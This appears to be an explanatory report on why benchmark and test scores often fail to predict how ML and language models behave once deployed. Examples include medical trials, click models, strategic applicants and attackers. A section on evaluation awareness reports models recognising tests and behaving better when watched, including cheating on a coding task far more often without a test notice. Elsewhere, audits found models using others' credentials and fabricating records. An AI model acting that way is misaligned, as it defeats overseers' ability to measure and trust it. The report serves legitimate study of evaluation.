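Part of the loss happened before the model answered. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important symptoms. More was lost afterwards, because only 34% of the 2.2 conditions the models suggested per conversation were relevant, and people were hardly better than chance at picking the relevant ones. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

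Ordinary tests would have given little warning. The models usually passed a set of 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases they scored above 80% while users succeeded less than 20% of the time. When the researchers replaced the people with language models playing patients, the simulated patients did better, and their results were only weakly related to those of the real people. The three models are old by now, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms, but a higher exam score would be poor evidence of that.

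*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between test scores and use in the laboratory. LLMs had outscored experts on written biology tests, which raised the fear that they could help beginners make dangerous viruses. In its trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks that model how a virus is made. Of the 77 people who had the internet and the leading models of the time, four (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet.

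The numbers were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't rule out that the models doubled the success rate. People with models reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps more often than the others did. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants struggled especially when they needed the models to recommend exact materials, which the models often got wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful source. The trial provides good evidence that the written tests overstated how much mid-2025 models helped beginners, but little about later models.

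Here it was welcome that the test result did not carry over to use, because the test measured a danger. But inferring behaviour in use from a test score is no safer in such cases, since someone who relies on a low danger score needs the same uniformity judgement as someone who relies on a high accuracy score.

A good test score may not carry over to use even when the users are professionals. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics where clinical officers, who have three years of medical training, treat most patients. The trial randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without an LLM that commented on their notes, and 9,691 patients took part. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the LLM group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics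 and officers, the estimated failure rate was slightly lower with the LLM, but the result was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

Experts reviewed 1,000 of the LLM's most serious warnings and rated the advice in 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of those cases and partly in another 57.3%, and the experts thought most of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Notes, diagnoses and treatment plans did improve. Agweyu and colleagues point out that treatment failure was rarer than they had expected, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

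Other trials had better results. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed cases of joint and immune disease with or without an LLM. Students with an LLM put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without one. In one case, 85.3% of the students with an LLM were right and none of the others were. The mammography trial by Lång and colleagues also had good results. Medical students probably know which details to pass on and can judge the reply, and in mammography the software receives the images without anyone describing them. If this explains the better results, the public would need more help from a chatbot than medical students do, even when the chatbot can produce the right answer.

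### Why the failures don't add up to a failure rate

Test scores carried over in about half of these studies. That share is weak evidence of how often they carry over in general, because the models studied were not a random sample of all models in use.

Suppose 200 hospitals install a model and it fails at 20 of them, or 10%. If researchers publish half of the failures, because they are surprising, and one in twenty of the successes, readers will see ten failures and nine successes, a failure rate of more than 50%. Vendors have an incentive to publicize successes instead, so a reader of their sales material could conclude that the model never fails. Many hospitals have no results to publish. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients.

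It is also hard to generalise from these studies. Zech and colleagues found three drops in five comparisons, all from the same three hospital systems, and whether a drop counts as clear depends partly on how many pneumonia cases the outside hospital had. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second sepsis model. The four health systems studied had the staff to run a study of this size, so they may not be typical of the rest.

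Some of the evidence suffers less from selection. Recht and colleagues tested a broad range of published models, not just disappointing ones, and Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began. Such studies estimate how much performance was lost in one particular move, under stated conditions. The regional hospital can use them to decide what to check, starting with the alert level, the scanners and how its staff would use the answers. It can't use them to work out the probability that its own installation will work. For that it would need a list of comparable installations, drawn up before the results were known, that included both failures and successes.

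## What if users, attackers or the model itself react?

A new scanner rota could disrupt the regional hospital's plans whether or not it installs the classifier, but other changes happen only if it does. Radiologists may look less closely at images that the classifier has cleared, and a clinic that earns more for treating pneumonia may learn which images the classifier flags. The hospital then has to compare the test with conditions that won't exist until the classifier is in use, so it can't make that comparison from past records alone.

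### A click model that distorts its own data

Bottou gave an example from websites that choose what to show by predicting clicks. Engineers often assume that the chance of a click is a position effect F multiplied by the item's own clickability G:

P(click) = F(position) × G(context, item)

The site puts the item with the highest G in the best position. In Bottou's example, the assumption is slightly wrong because the position effect also depends on the context, such as the kind of page. The true effect is 0.8 for the top position and 0.2 for the one below in context C1, and 0.6 and 0.4 in context C2. The model has to use one pair of numbers for both contexts, such as 0.7 and 0.3. Each context has two items, with true clickabilities of 0.12 and 0.10.

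Suppose the weaker item starts on top in C1. Visitors click on it 0.8 × 0.10 = 8% of the time. When the engineers retrain the model, it divides this rate by 0.7 and estimates a clickability of 0.114. Visitors click on the better item, in the lower position, 0.2 × 0.12 = 2.4% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0.024 / 0.3 = 0.080, so the weaker item stays on top.

| Context | Item on top | Estimate for the top item | Estimate for the lower item | After retraining |
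|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | better | 0.137 | 0.067 | same order |
| C1 | weaker | 0.114 | 0.080 | same order |
| C2 | better | 0.103 | 0.133 | items swap |
| C2 | weaker | 0.086 | 0.160 | items swap |

In C1, whichever item starts on top stays there. In C2, the items change places every time the engineers retrain the model on the latest clicks.

A held-out test would miss both problems. If the test clicks come from the same period as the training clicks, the model predicts them perfectly. For the weaker item on top in C1, it correctly predicts a click rate of 0.7 × 0.114 = 8%. It is wrong only about the order that the site never shows, with the better item on top, where it predicts 5.6% for that item and the true rate is 9.6%.

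Engineers can look for such errors by showing a few items at random, but Bottou described how a second program can spoil this check too. One team chooses the recommendations and includes some random ones. Another team's program predicts what users will like and prints everything else in smaller type. This program shrinks the random recommendations, which then get even fewer clicks. The first team sees its experiments fail, concludes that its model is already about as good as possible, and experiments less.

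### Predictions that change what they predict

Researchers call a prediction performative if making it changes the thing it predicts. In an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a family learns that a model predicts a pupil's success partly from the number of books at home, and buys more books.

The ordinary expected error is an average over one fixed distribution. Here the distribution depends on the model, so researchers write D(θ) for the distribution that results from deploying a model with settings θ. The performative risk is the expected error on that distribution:

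PR(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; z)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The settings θ appear twice because they determine both the model's answers and the cases it receives. A held-out test scores the new model's answers on cases collected before the model was deployed.

Data collected after deployment can be misleading. Suppose a classifier agrees with radiologists' unaided readings on 85% of X-rays. The radiologists then start to see its answer first, and adopt it in 40% of the cases where they would have disagreed. If their readings serve as the labels, the classifier's measured accuracy rises to 85 + 0.4 × 15 = 91%, although it hasn't changed. Now suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would develop sepsis, and early treatment prevents it in 10 of them. The records will show 10 correct alarms instead of 20. A model retrained on those records will underestimate such patients' risk and may stop flagging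 them.

*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves error bounds for cases where predictions change the sample used for learning, the wider population, or both. In the worst case, the predictions make themselves true in the sample but false in the population, so the model looks accurate on the data while performing badly in the population. The paper also finds that the more predictions change the world, the less can be learned from it.

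When a model is retrained to account for these changes, deploying it changes the data again, a cycle that *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes. Repeated retraining can settle on a model that is the best one for the data it produces, even though another model might do better on the different data it would produce. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) splits each round's shift into a part caused by the model and a part caused by outside events such as seasons and policy changes. When both are present, the goal can no longer be simply to settle on a fixed model. The hospital would also struggle to tell the two parts apart, since a fall in pneumonia diagnoses after installation could come from the classifier or from a mild winter.

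### Loan applicants who adapt

A classifier's error can change when people adapt to it. *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes a loan applicant with $40,000 of debt and $20,000 of savings. The bank's model penalises debt more heavily than it rewards savings, so the applicant uses all the savings to pay off half the debt, which raises the applicant's score without changing their net worth.

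Their bound on the change is the one by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues for two hospitals, with the distribution that a classifier h induces, D(h), as the target:

R_D(h)(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½d + λ

As before, d is the difference between the inputs and λ is the smallest combined error of any one classifier.

A simplified version of their loan example shows what each term does. Applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The bank lends to everyone who scores 0.5 or more, and exactly those people would repay, so its error is zero. Applicants between 0.4 and 0.5 then try to raise their scores. Half of them, or 5% of all applicants, succeed, and their new scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.8. The class contains one classifier for each possible cut-off score.

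| What the applicants changed | ½d | λ | Bound on the error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their real finances, so they would now repay | 5% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Only the figures that the model uses | 5% | 5% | 10% | 5% |

The scores look the same in both rows, so the bank can't use them to tell which row applies. Research also differs on whether adapting to a model changes a person's true qualification. According to Chen and colleagues, the classic work on strategic behaviour treated every adaptation as manipulation that leaves true qualification unchanged, while their own example assumes that people who improve their features may become better qualified.

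Chen and colleagues also prove that some errors are unavoidable. If the share of applicants who would repay rises by 20 percentage points after deployment, but the share the classifier approves rises by only 10, its error rate must be at least 5% before deployment, after it, or both.

The bank can't calculate the upper bound in advance, because D(h) doesn't exist until it deploys the classifier. Chen and colleagues suggest assuming a model of how people will respond and calculating the bound under that model. This is reasonable, but the bank then has to judge how people will behave instead of judging that two environments are alike.

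Users can also change in ways that don't show up in a log of inputs and answers. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, cite a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. Students with access to an ordinary GPT-4 chat did better than the control group in practice sessions but worse once they lost access. A version with tutoring safeguards largely avoided this harm. Both versions would have looked successful if only the assisted answers had been scored.

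### Attackers

Loan applicants mostly want a loan, and any errors they cause are a side effect, whereas an attacker wants to cause errors. Spelda and Stritecky describe a range of assumptions about attackers. At one end, nobody will attack the model, and only ordinary shifts matter. At the other end, an unknown number of attackers have no limits on what they can do. The test data and the data in use may then have nothing in common, and, as in the no-free-lunch theorem, there is no reason to expect any one model to do better than another.

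Real deployments fall between these ends. Where they fall depends on what people know about the likely attackers, and Spelda and Stritecky warn that this knowledge may be poor or biased. They conclude that such a model can at best be optimal relative to what people currently believe about its attackers.

Average accuracy provides no information about inputs that someone has chosen. Suppose the classifier is wrong about a group of unusual images that make up one in a million X-rays at the city hospital. These images add at most 0.0001 percentage points to its expected error, and a test set of 10,000 has only a 1% chance of containing even one of them. An attacker who can produce such images will send nothing else, and the classifier will be wrong every time. If attackers supply a share q of all the cases, the error can be as high as

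(1 − q) × R + q

If a spam filter is wrong about 1% of ordinary messages, and a tenth of all messages come from people who have found a way past it, its overall error rate is 10.9%.

Such inputs exist partly because of how engineers train models. Empirical risk minimisation uses any pattern that predicts the labels, including patterns that people can't perceive or understand. Spelda and Stritecky argue that nobody can make a uniformity judgement about these patterns, and that many of them probably hold only in the training and test data. Attackers may also interfere with the training or test data, which would make the test score itself unreliable.

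Engineers can improve on an average score by stating what an attacker can change and by how much, then looking for the worst result within those limits. This gives the buyer a robustness claim in Freiesleben and Grote's sense, with a stated domain, but the claim doesn't cover attackers who go outside the limits. A record with no attacks is also weak evidence that a model is secure, because an attacker has a reason to wait until an attack is worth the most.

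### Can the model recognise a test?

The text a language model receives often contains signs that the model is being tested. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI lists several such signs, including inconsistent replies from simulated tools, synthetic data, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular behaviour. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to notice such signs and tell a test from real use.

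It could break the link between test and use even if every test task were a random sample of what users ask. The signs of a test would work like the scanner mark, except that they would appear on most test cases and hardly any real ones. Let a be the share of test cases that the model treats as a test, and b the share of real cases that it mistakes for one. Let p_T be how often it misbehaves when it treats a case as a test, and p_U how often it does so otherwise. If nothing else differs, then

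misbehaviour in tests − misbehaviour in use = (a − b) × (p_T − p_U)

Suppose a model classifies a = 80% of tests and b = 10% of real uses as tests. It misbehaves in p_T = 1% of the cases it classifies as tests and p_U = 11% of the others. Testers would then see misbehaviour in 3% of cases and users in 10%. The gap equals (a − b)(p_U − p_T), where the first factor measures how well the model distinguishes tests from real use and the second measures how much that classification changes its behaviour. If either factor is zero, there is no gap, so a model that recognises every test could still get a score that matches its behaviour in use, provided it behaves the same way in both.

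There is good evidence that models can recognize tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to tell tests from real use across 13 benchmarks, and they rated a test as more likely than a real case to be a test more than 75% of the time. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, by Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, examined the internal activity of 15 models of different sizes and found that the distinction between tests and real use grows steadily clearer with size.

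Models that can recognise a test rarely mention it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared internal activity with written output in six models that anyone can download. At the best layer of each network, a simple measurement of this activity separated test prompts from real conversations with an AUC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness of being tested, and the internal measurement barely predicted which answers did. Part of the internal signal may reflect style, since the test prompts came from benchmarks and the real ones from ordinary chats. Even so, counting how often a model mentions a test is a poor way to measure how often it recognises one.

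The system cards that developers publish with new models provide similar evidence. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests more often than its predecessor (80% of the time, up from 72%) but disclosed this less often (in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%). Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model voiced awareness of being tested significantly more than earlier models did. But such counts can rise for other reasons. Claude Mythos Preview commented on testing about 30% more than Opus 4.6, according to notes on its card, also titled *Evaluation Awareness*, and Anthropic attributed the increase mostly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them.

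Training seems to strengthen the tendency. Heidari and colleagues found the internal distinction in two models before they were trained as assistants, and it became clearer with the first stage of that training. OpenAI found that as training for general capabilities went on, o3 and later models reasoned more about how someone would grade or oversee them, in games as well as in safety tests. The overview *where we are on evaluation awareness* adds that Anthropic accidentally trained two models against their written reasoning, which may have taught them to leave such remarks out.

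### Does recognition change what the model does?

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema, a writer on the forum LessWrong, examines the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each test conversation. The judge connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of conversations for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how the choices changed, or by how much, so a reader doesn't know whether to raise or lower the safety scores.

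A direct way to find out whether a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested is to tell it so. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice took a programming task that invites cheating and added a line at the start stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds, 34% may underestimate cheating in real use, because the model may have suspected a test in some of the runs without the line. Suppose it did so in 30% of those runs and cheated in 7% of that 30%. It must then have cheated in about 46% of the rest.

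A larger experiment tested ten models, none of them recent. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* reports that Ray, Srivastava and colleagues gave the models everyday dilemmas and a rule to follow. The models followed the rule more often when told that someone might check their answers. The average increase was about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers worded the rules differently for different values, so they can't fully separate the effect of the value from the effect of the wording.

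These results suggest that models behave better when they are being tested, but they can also behave worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in real use. The test checked whether a model respects warnings it comes across during a task, and the real cases came from anonymised logs of a programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 points according to Infobae. Their reasoning referred to being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

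Success depended on the purpose that a model attributed to the test. A model succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because it treated the real warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then changed the prompts. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose raised their scores substantially and naming the wrong one lowered them. This experiment is better evidence than the comparison with real use, because the test cases and real cases in that comparison matched only roughly.

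So testers can't correct a score by subtracting a standard amount. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats evaluation awareness as something that can bias an estimate in either direction. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge a new model's alignment because the model remarked so often that it was being tested that the results were unreliable.

### A model for everything has no typical user

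The regional hospital at least knows that it wants to sample the X-rays it will take next year, but the developer of a general-purpose language model has no such clear target. Suppose a model answers 95% of programming questions and 65% of medical questions correctly. If 90% of the questions it gets are about programming and the rest are about medicine, its overall accuracy is 92%. If those shares are reversed, its accuracy is 68%. Both averages are correct, and nobody has agreed which mix of questions the score should describe.

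Mukundan and colleagues argue that more data won't remove the difficulty. A mathematician can always define a distribution over all possible inputs, but that gives no reason to think future conversations will follow it. What people type depends on the interface, their own aims and the model's last reply. The mix probably also changes as models improve, because people bring harder tasks to a model that handled the easy ones. They conclude that a benchmark average doesn't guarantee how well a model will perform in future use when nobody can justify the assumptions connecting the test cases to that use.

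### Narrower uses, real traffic and staged release

They propose narrowing the permitted use until it is definite enough to sample. They want regulators to require stated limits on the tasks, users, languages, interface, tools and model version. For example, a hospital could allow a language model only to summarise emergency visits, which researchers can test. Williams and colleagues, cited by Mukundan and colleagues, studied GPT-4's summaries of 100 visits and found that 42% contained invented information and 47% left out something clinically relevant, although the average potential for harm was low. Such a result is much more useful to the hospital than a score on a general medical exam. But the developer gives up much of what makes a general model attractive, staff may still use it for other things, and the evidence no longer applies once the developer changes the model.

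Developers can also build tests from real use. After incidents with a model designed for long tasks, OpenAI turned the failures it had observed into tests, and found that a model that improved on them also behaved more safely in actual use. This is evidence that the tests measured something real, though it comes from the developer itself. Such tests can include only failures that somebody noticed. Replaying old conversations is also difficult, because a new model may answer the first message differently. The user's recorded second message then no longer fits, and the rest of the conversation has to be simulated. OpenAI warns that models can notice inconsistencies in such simulations even when the original conversations are real, and that a simulated environment that convinces one generation of models may not convince the next.

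Developers can also use other programs to search for failures. OpenAI gives auditing agents a large amount of computing power to look for bad behaviour, and the agents have found models that used other people's credentials and fabricated records. Such a search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often users will encounter it, because the agents look where failures are likely.

The remaining option is to release the model in stages, starting with a few users, and watch what happens. These users are real, so the developer doesn't have to imitate real use. OpenAI had deployed the long-task model only internally when the incidents happened, and could pause it and rebuild the safeguards before releasing it more widely. But early users are rarely typical of later ones, and employees who know the system may be the least typical. Attackers can also wait for the full release. The developer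 learns little about rare failures from a small release. If 10,000 independent sessions pass without a serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, ten million sessions a month would produce about 3,000 serious failures.

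## What does a good case for deployment contain, and how sure must it be?

A high mark in a school maths test shows that a pupil answered those questions well. A college that uses the mark to choose engineering students infers much more from it. Researchers in educational testing have studied such inferences for decades, and many of them hold that only a particular conclusion drawn from the scores can be valid, not the test itself. Freiesleben and Zezulka take this argument-based account of validity mainly from the testing researcher Michael Kane and apply it to machine learning.

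### Measurement plus assumptions

They write the basic requirement as

M ∧ A → I

The measurement M and the assumptions A must together imply the intended inference I. For the regional hospital, M is the city hospital's result of 9,200 correct labels out of 10,000, and I is the claim that the classifier will do about as well on the regional hospital's patients. M alone doesn't imply I, so the vendor has to name assumptions that would, together with M, imply I, and then defend them.

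This turns the uniformity judgement in A into a written premise, so people can look for evidence against it. It doesn't solve Hume's problem, because A will always include such a judgement.

A long inference usually consists of several shorter ones, each with its own conditions. The step from the test cases to more cases of the same kind needs a test set that is independent, random and large enough. The step to other datasets needs scores that stay stable when the data change. The step from a dataset to a task such as "detecting pneumonia" needs labels and a measure of success that fit the task. Kane compares these steps to the spans of a bridge, because one broken span stops the traffic. People should therefore spend their effort on the weakest step. For the regional hospital, the main weakness is rarely the size of the test set.

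Acting on the scores also requires a rule that reflects the real costs and benefits, is fair to different groups of patients, and has no bad side effects that another rule would avoid. Mukundan and colleagues show how easily people skip these steps. An employer trains a model to predict how long employees stay, takes a forecast of a short stay as a sign that an applicant lacks diligence, and rejects the applicant. The forecast may be accurate, but it doesn't measure diligence, because people also leave jobs for better offers or because of bad working conditions.

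### The X-ray classifier in four steps

Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt a standard procedure from psychological and educational testing to scientific conclusions drawn from benchmarks. It has four steps: define the inference, specify its conditions, collect evidence for and against them, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. A hospital can use the same procedure to decide whether to deploy a model.

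The regional hospital might start with the vendor's sentence, "The classifier detects pneumonia with 92% accuracy." This is too vague to check. A better version is "Over the next year, the classifier will correctly classify 92% of adult chest X-rays at the regional hospital, so radiologists need not read the ones it clears." The table lists conditions that must hold for this claim to be true, with examples of what the hospital might find.

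| Condition | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| The city score is sound | The engineers scored the classifier once, on new patients | None found |
| The classifier's cues mean the same at both hospitals | Both use the same make of scanner | The regional hospital also uses portable machines |
| Both hospitals mean the same by "pneumonia" | Radiologists assign the labels at both | None found in 50 records |
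| Accuracy measures what matters | It counts every error | With pneumonia in 10% of patients, a program that always answers "no pneumonia" is 90% accurate |
| Leaving cleared X-rays unread does more good than harm | It saves radiologists' time | Nobody has counted the missed pneumonias |

The evidence doesn't support the claim, but it may support a narrower one: "For six months, the classifier can put adult X-rays from the fixed scanners in order of urgency, while radiologists still read every image." This claim needs weaker conditions. If the classifier is useless at the regional hospital, some patients will wait longer for a reading, but a radiologist will still see every X-ray. The hospital then repeats the steps for the new claim, which needs evidence about delays that the old one didn't.

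Freiesleben and Zezulka's own example of narrowing a conclusion concerns a low score. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 teams used a survey of 4,242 families, with 12,942 recorded features, to predict how the lives of American teenagers would turn out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best model scored 0.23 for whether a household suffered material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept only the conclusion that predictions from the data typically available are likely to be poor. Some readers drew the stronger conclusion that life outcomes are unpredictable, which the results don't establish. The sample was small for so many features, and other researchers who later interviewed 40 of the children and their families found causes that the survey had missed. For instance, one girl with better grades than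 predicted had strong support from people outside her immediate family.

### What 200 local X-rays buy

The condition about cues is the hardest to defend because it compares two hospitals. The regional hospital can avoid the comparison by labelling some of its own X-rays. By Hoeffding's bound, 200 randomly chosen cases give a margin of 9.6 percentage points at 95% confidence. If the classifier gets 184 of them right (92%), its accuracy there is at least 82.4%. A method that uses the observed score gives a tighter range of about 87% to 95%.

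That is much less precise than the city hospital's margin of 1.4 points, but it applies to the hospital where the model would be used. The work required is also modest. If two radiologists each spend three minutes on every image, 200 X-rays take them 20 hours in total.

If 10% of patients have pneumonia, a random sample of 200 will include only about 20 who have it. A hospital that wants to leave cleared X-rays unread should therefore sample from the cleared ones. If it picks 100 of them at random and none shows pneumonia, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of all cleared X-rays show it.

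The hospital still has to assume that later patients will resemble the ones it sampled, so it has replaced an assumption about two hospitals with one about a single hospital over time. The new assumption is usually easier to check, because staff at the regional hospital know when a new scanner arrives or a manager changes the rota, but may not know what happened at the city hospital. It isn't always safer, since an epidemic can change a hospital's patients within weeks.

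### Silent trials and monitoring

A silent trial checks the assumption before the classifier can affect anyone. For several weeks the classifier runs on new X-rays, nobody on the ward sees its answers, and the hospital compares them with the doctors' own diagnoses. This can expose faults that a test on old files would miss, such as images that arrive in an unexpected format or too late to be useful. Because the doctors don't see the answers, the classifier can't influence the labels, but the trial also provides no evidence about what the doctors will do with the answers. Much of the benefit disappeared at that step in the studies of language models with users.

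After the launch, the hospital has to keep checking the classifier. For example, it could pick 50 X-rays at random each month, have radiologists label them without seeing the classifier's answers, and investigate if the classifier got nine or more wrong.

| True accuracy | Chance of an alarm in a given month | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 92% (no change) | 1.7% | 60 months |
| 88% | 14% | 7 months |
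| 80% | 69% | 1.4 months |
| 50% | almost 100% | 1 month |

The scheme would quickly catch the collapse of the mark-reading classifier and would rarely raise a false alarm. But a fall of four points would still have about a 40% chance of going unnoticed for half a year. To reduce that chance, the hospital could label more X-rays or lower the alarm level, though a lower level would cause more false alarms. Tests for shifts in the unlabelled images are a useful supplement because they can run every day with little effort, but they miss changes in what the labels mean.

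All this measures the classifier, while the hospital is deploying a combination of software and people. In *READY or Not* (2026), Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that sells AI evaluation services, propose testing the combination:

1. Run the AI system on cases from the workflow where people will use it.
2. Find the cheapest rule for sending cases to a human that reaches a required level of reliability.
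3. Freeze the rule and test it on cases that played no part in choosing it.

They tried this on 750 cases from an audit of patient records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Two of the 16 systems they tested, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed humans to review 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. An accuracy score doesn't measure this difference, which depends on whether a system's stated confidence helps people find its mistakes.

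The procedure still assumes that the test cases are i.i.d. draws from the workflow, so the regional hospital would need to supply its own test cases. It also takes the hospital's target as given. A target of 76% would be alarming for some medical uses and acceptable for others, and testing cannot determine whether it is acceptable for a particular use.

### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose the regional hospital thinks there is an 80% chance that conditions there match the city hospital's well enough. Let b be the benefit of installing the classifier if they match and h the harm if they don't, and count not installing it as zero. If p is the probability of a match, installing is better on average when

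p × b > (1 − p) × h, which means p > h / (b + h)

How high p, the probability that deployment helps, must be depends on the sizes of the benefit and the harm. With a benefit of 1 and a harm of 9, p has to exceed 90%. At 80%, the expected result is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the hospital should wait.

| Use | Benefit if conditions match | Harm if they don't | Confidence needed | Install at 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
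| Leave cleared X-rays unread | 1 | 9 | 90% | No |
| Read every X-ray, most urgent first | 2 | 1 | 33% | Yes |
| Screen patients at a clinic without a radiologist | 6 | 9 | 60% | Yes |

The clinic would suffer the same harm as the first hospital, but it has more to gain because its patients currently get no reading. The two directors can agree on all the evidence and reasonably make opposite decisions.

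Philosophers call the danger of acting on a wrong conclusion inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid judging it. Someone who accepts a hypothesis has decided the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We can tolerate more errors from a program that recognises human shapes if it switches on an office light than if it steers a car.

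When people aren't confident enough to deploy, they can collect evidence before deciding, and the formula also shows how much that evidence is worth. If a local test would reveal for certain whether conditions match, the hospital could install the classifier only if they do. Its expected benefit would then be 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, instead of the zero it gets by refusing. Any such test is worth running if its burden, in the same units, is less than 0.8.

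They can also reduce the harm. Suppose the harm of 9 builds up evenly over a year in which nobody notices the mismatch. If monitoring leads the hospital to switch the classifier off after three months, the harm is 2.25 and the confidence needed drops to 2.25 / 3.25 = 69%. The hospital could then install it at 80% confidence. This works only for harms that build up gradually. A single missed case can be fatal in the first week, and if a model helps someone build a weapon, all the harm may happen before anyone can withdraw it.

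Often people can't agree on one value for p. Estimates from the classifier's ten earlier installations ranged from 50% to 100%, depending on which hospitals counted as comparable. Mukundan and colleagues, drawing on the economist Charles Manski, suggest asking whether the action is justified for every value in the range. Reading the most urgent X-rays first is justified throughout, since it requires only 33%. Leaving X-rays unread requires 90%, so the hospital would have to collect more evidence before doing that.

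The formula leaves out how benefits and harms are spread among people. A classifier that helps most patients can do badly on images from portable machines, which staff use for patients too ill to move. Installing it may still be beneficial on average, which is why Freiesleben and Zezulka include fairness to subgroups as a separate condition.

### Do these choices make the algorithm value-laden?

The hospital's director decides how bad each kind of error is, but engineers have usually made similar choices before she sees the product. Suppose a classifier estimates the probability of pneumonia and flags an X-ray when the estimate exceeds a threshold. Any threshold implies a judgment about how bad a missed pneumonia is compared with a false alarm. The right threshold is 50% if the engineers treat the two as equally bad, and 10% if they treat a missed pneumonia as nine times as bad.

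The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson develops this into a general argument in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*. She starts from Hume's point that data alone never settle a conclusion about new cases, so every learning program needs further assumptions. Defenders of value-free science reply that these assumptions can serve only the aim of finding the truth. They usually cite a list of criteria by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, which includes accuracy, simplicity and consistency with accepted theories. Johnson, building on work by the philosopher Helen Longino, argues that nobody can keep this list free of social values. Anyone who justifies choosing it over other lists will appeal to social aims, and in an unequal society even a preference for simplicity can carry social assumptions.

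Johnson's example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 at the same dose for men and women. The trials hadn't allowed for average differences in how men and women metabolise drugs. Twenty years later, research on driving found that women had been getting nearly twice the dose they should, which left many unfit to drive the next morning. She argues that treating the male body as standard, though it seemed a harmless simplification, reflected and reinforced men's privileged position.

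The case can also be read as a factual error. The researchers made a uniformity judgement, that what held for men would also hold for women, and it was false. Concern for accuracy was reason enough to reject it, although social attitudes may well explain why nobody checked.

Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning* (2025), defends a similar distinction. He examines engineers' reasons for their choices in a 1989 program that read handwritten digits from American postcodes. Its designers built in the assumption that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting elsewhere. They did so because they believed it was true of images, which is an epistemic reason. They had other reasons for some details, such as the measure of error, which was convenient to compute. Sterkenburg therefore agrees that value judgements are inevitable in practice, but denies that epistemic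 reasons are really value judgements.

He also answers the argument from Hume. If nothing can ultimately justify an inductive assumption, then ethical and political values can't either, since if they could, they would solve the problem of induction. So the lack of final epistemic reasons for an assumption doesn't show that values must justify it.

Sterkenburg doesn't try to refute the argument from inductive risk, which he says philosophers generally consider the strongest. He applies it to the decision that a test score is good enough. So he and Johnson are closer on the decision to deploy than their papers suggest.

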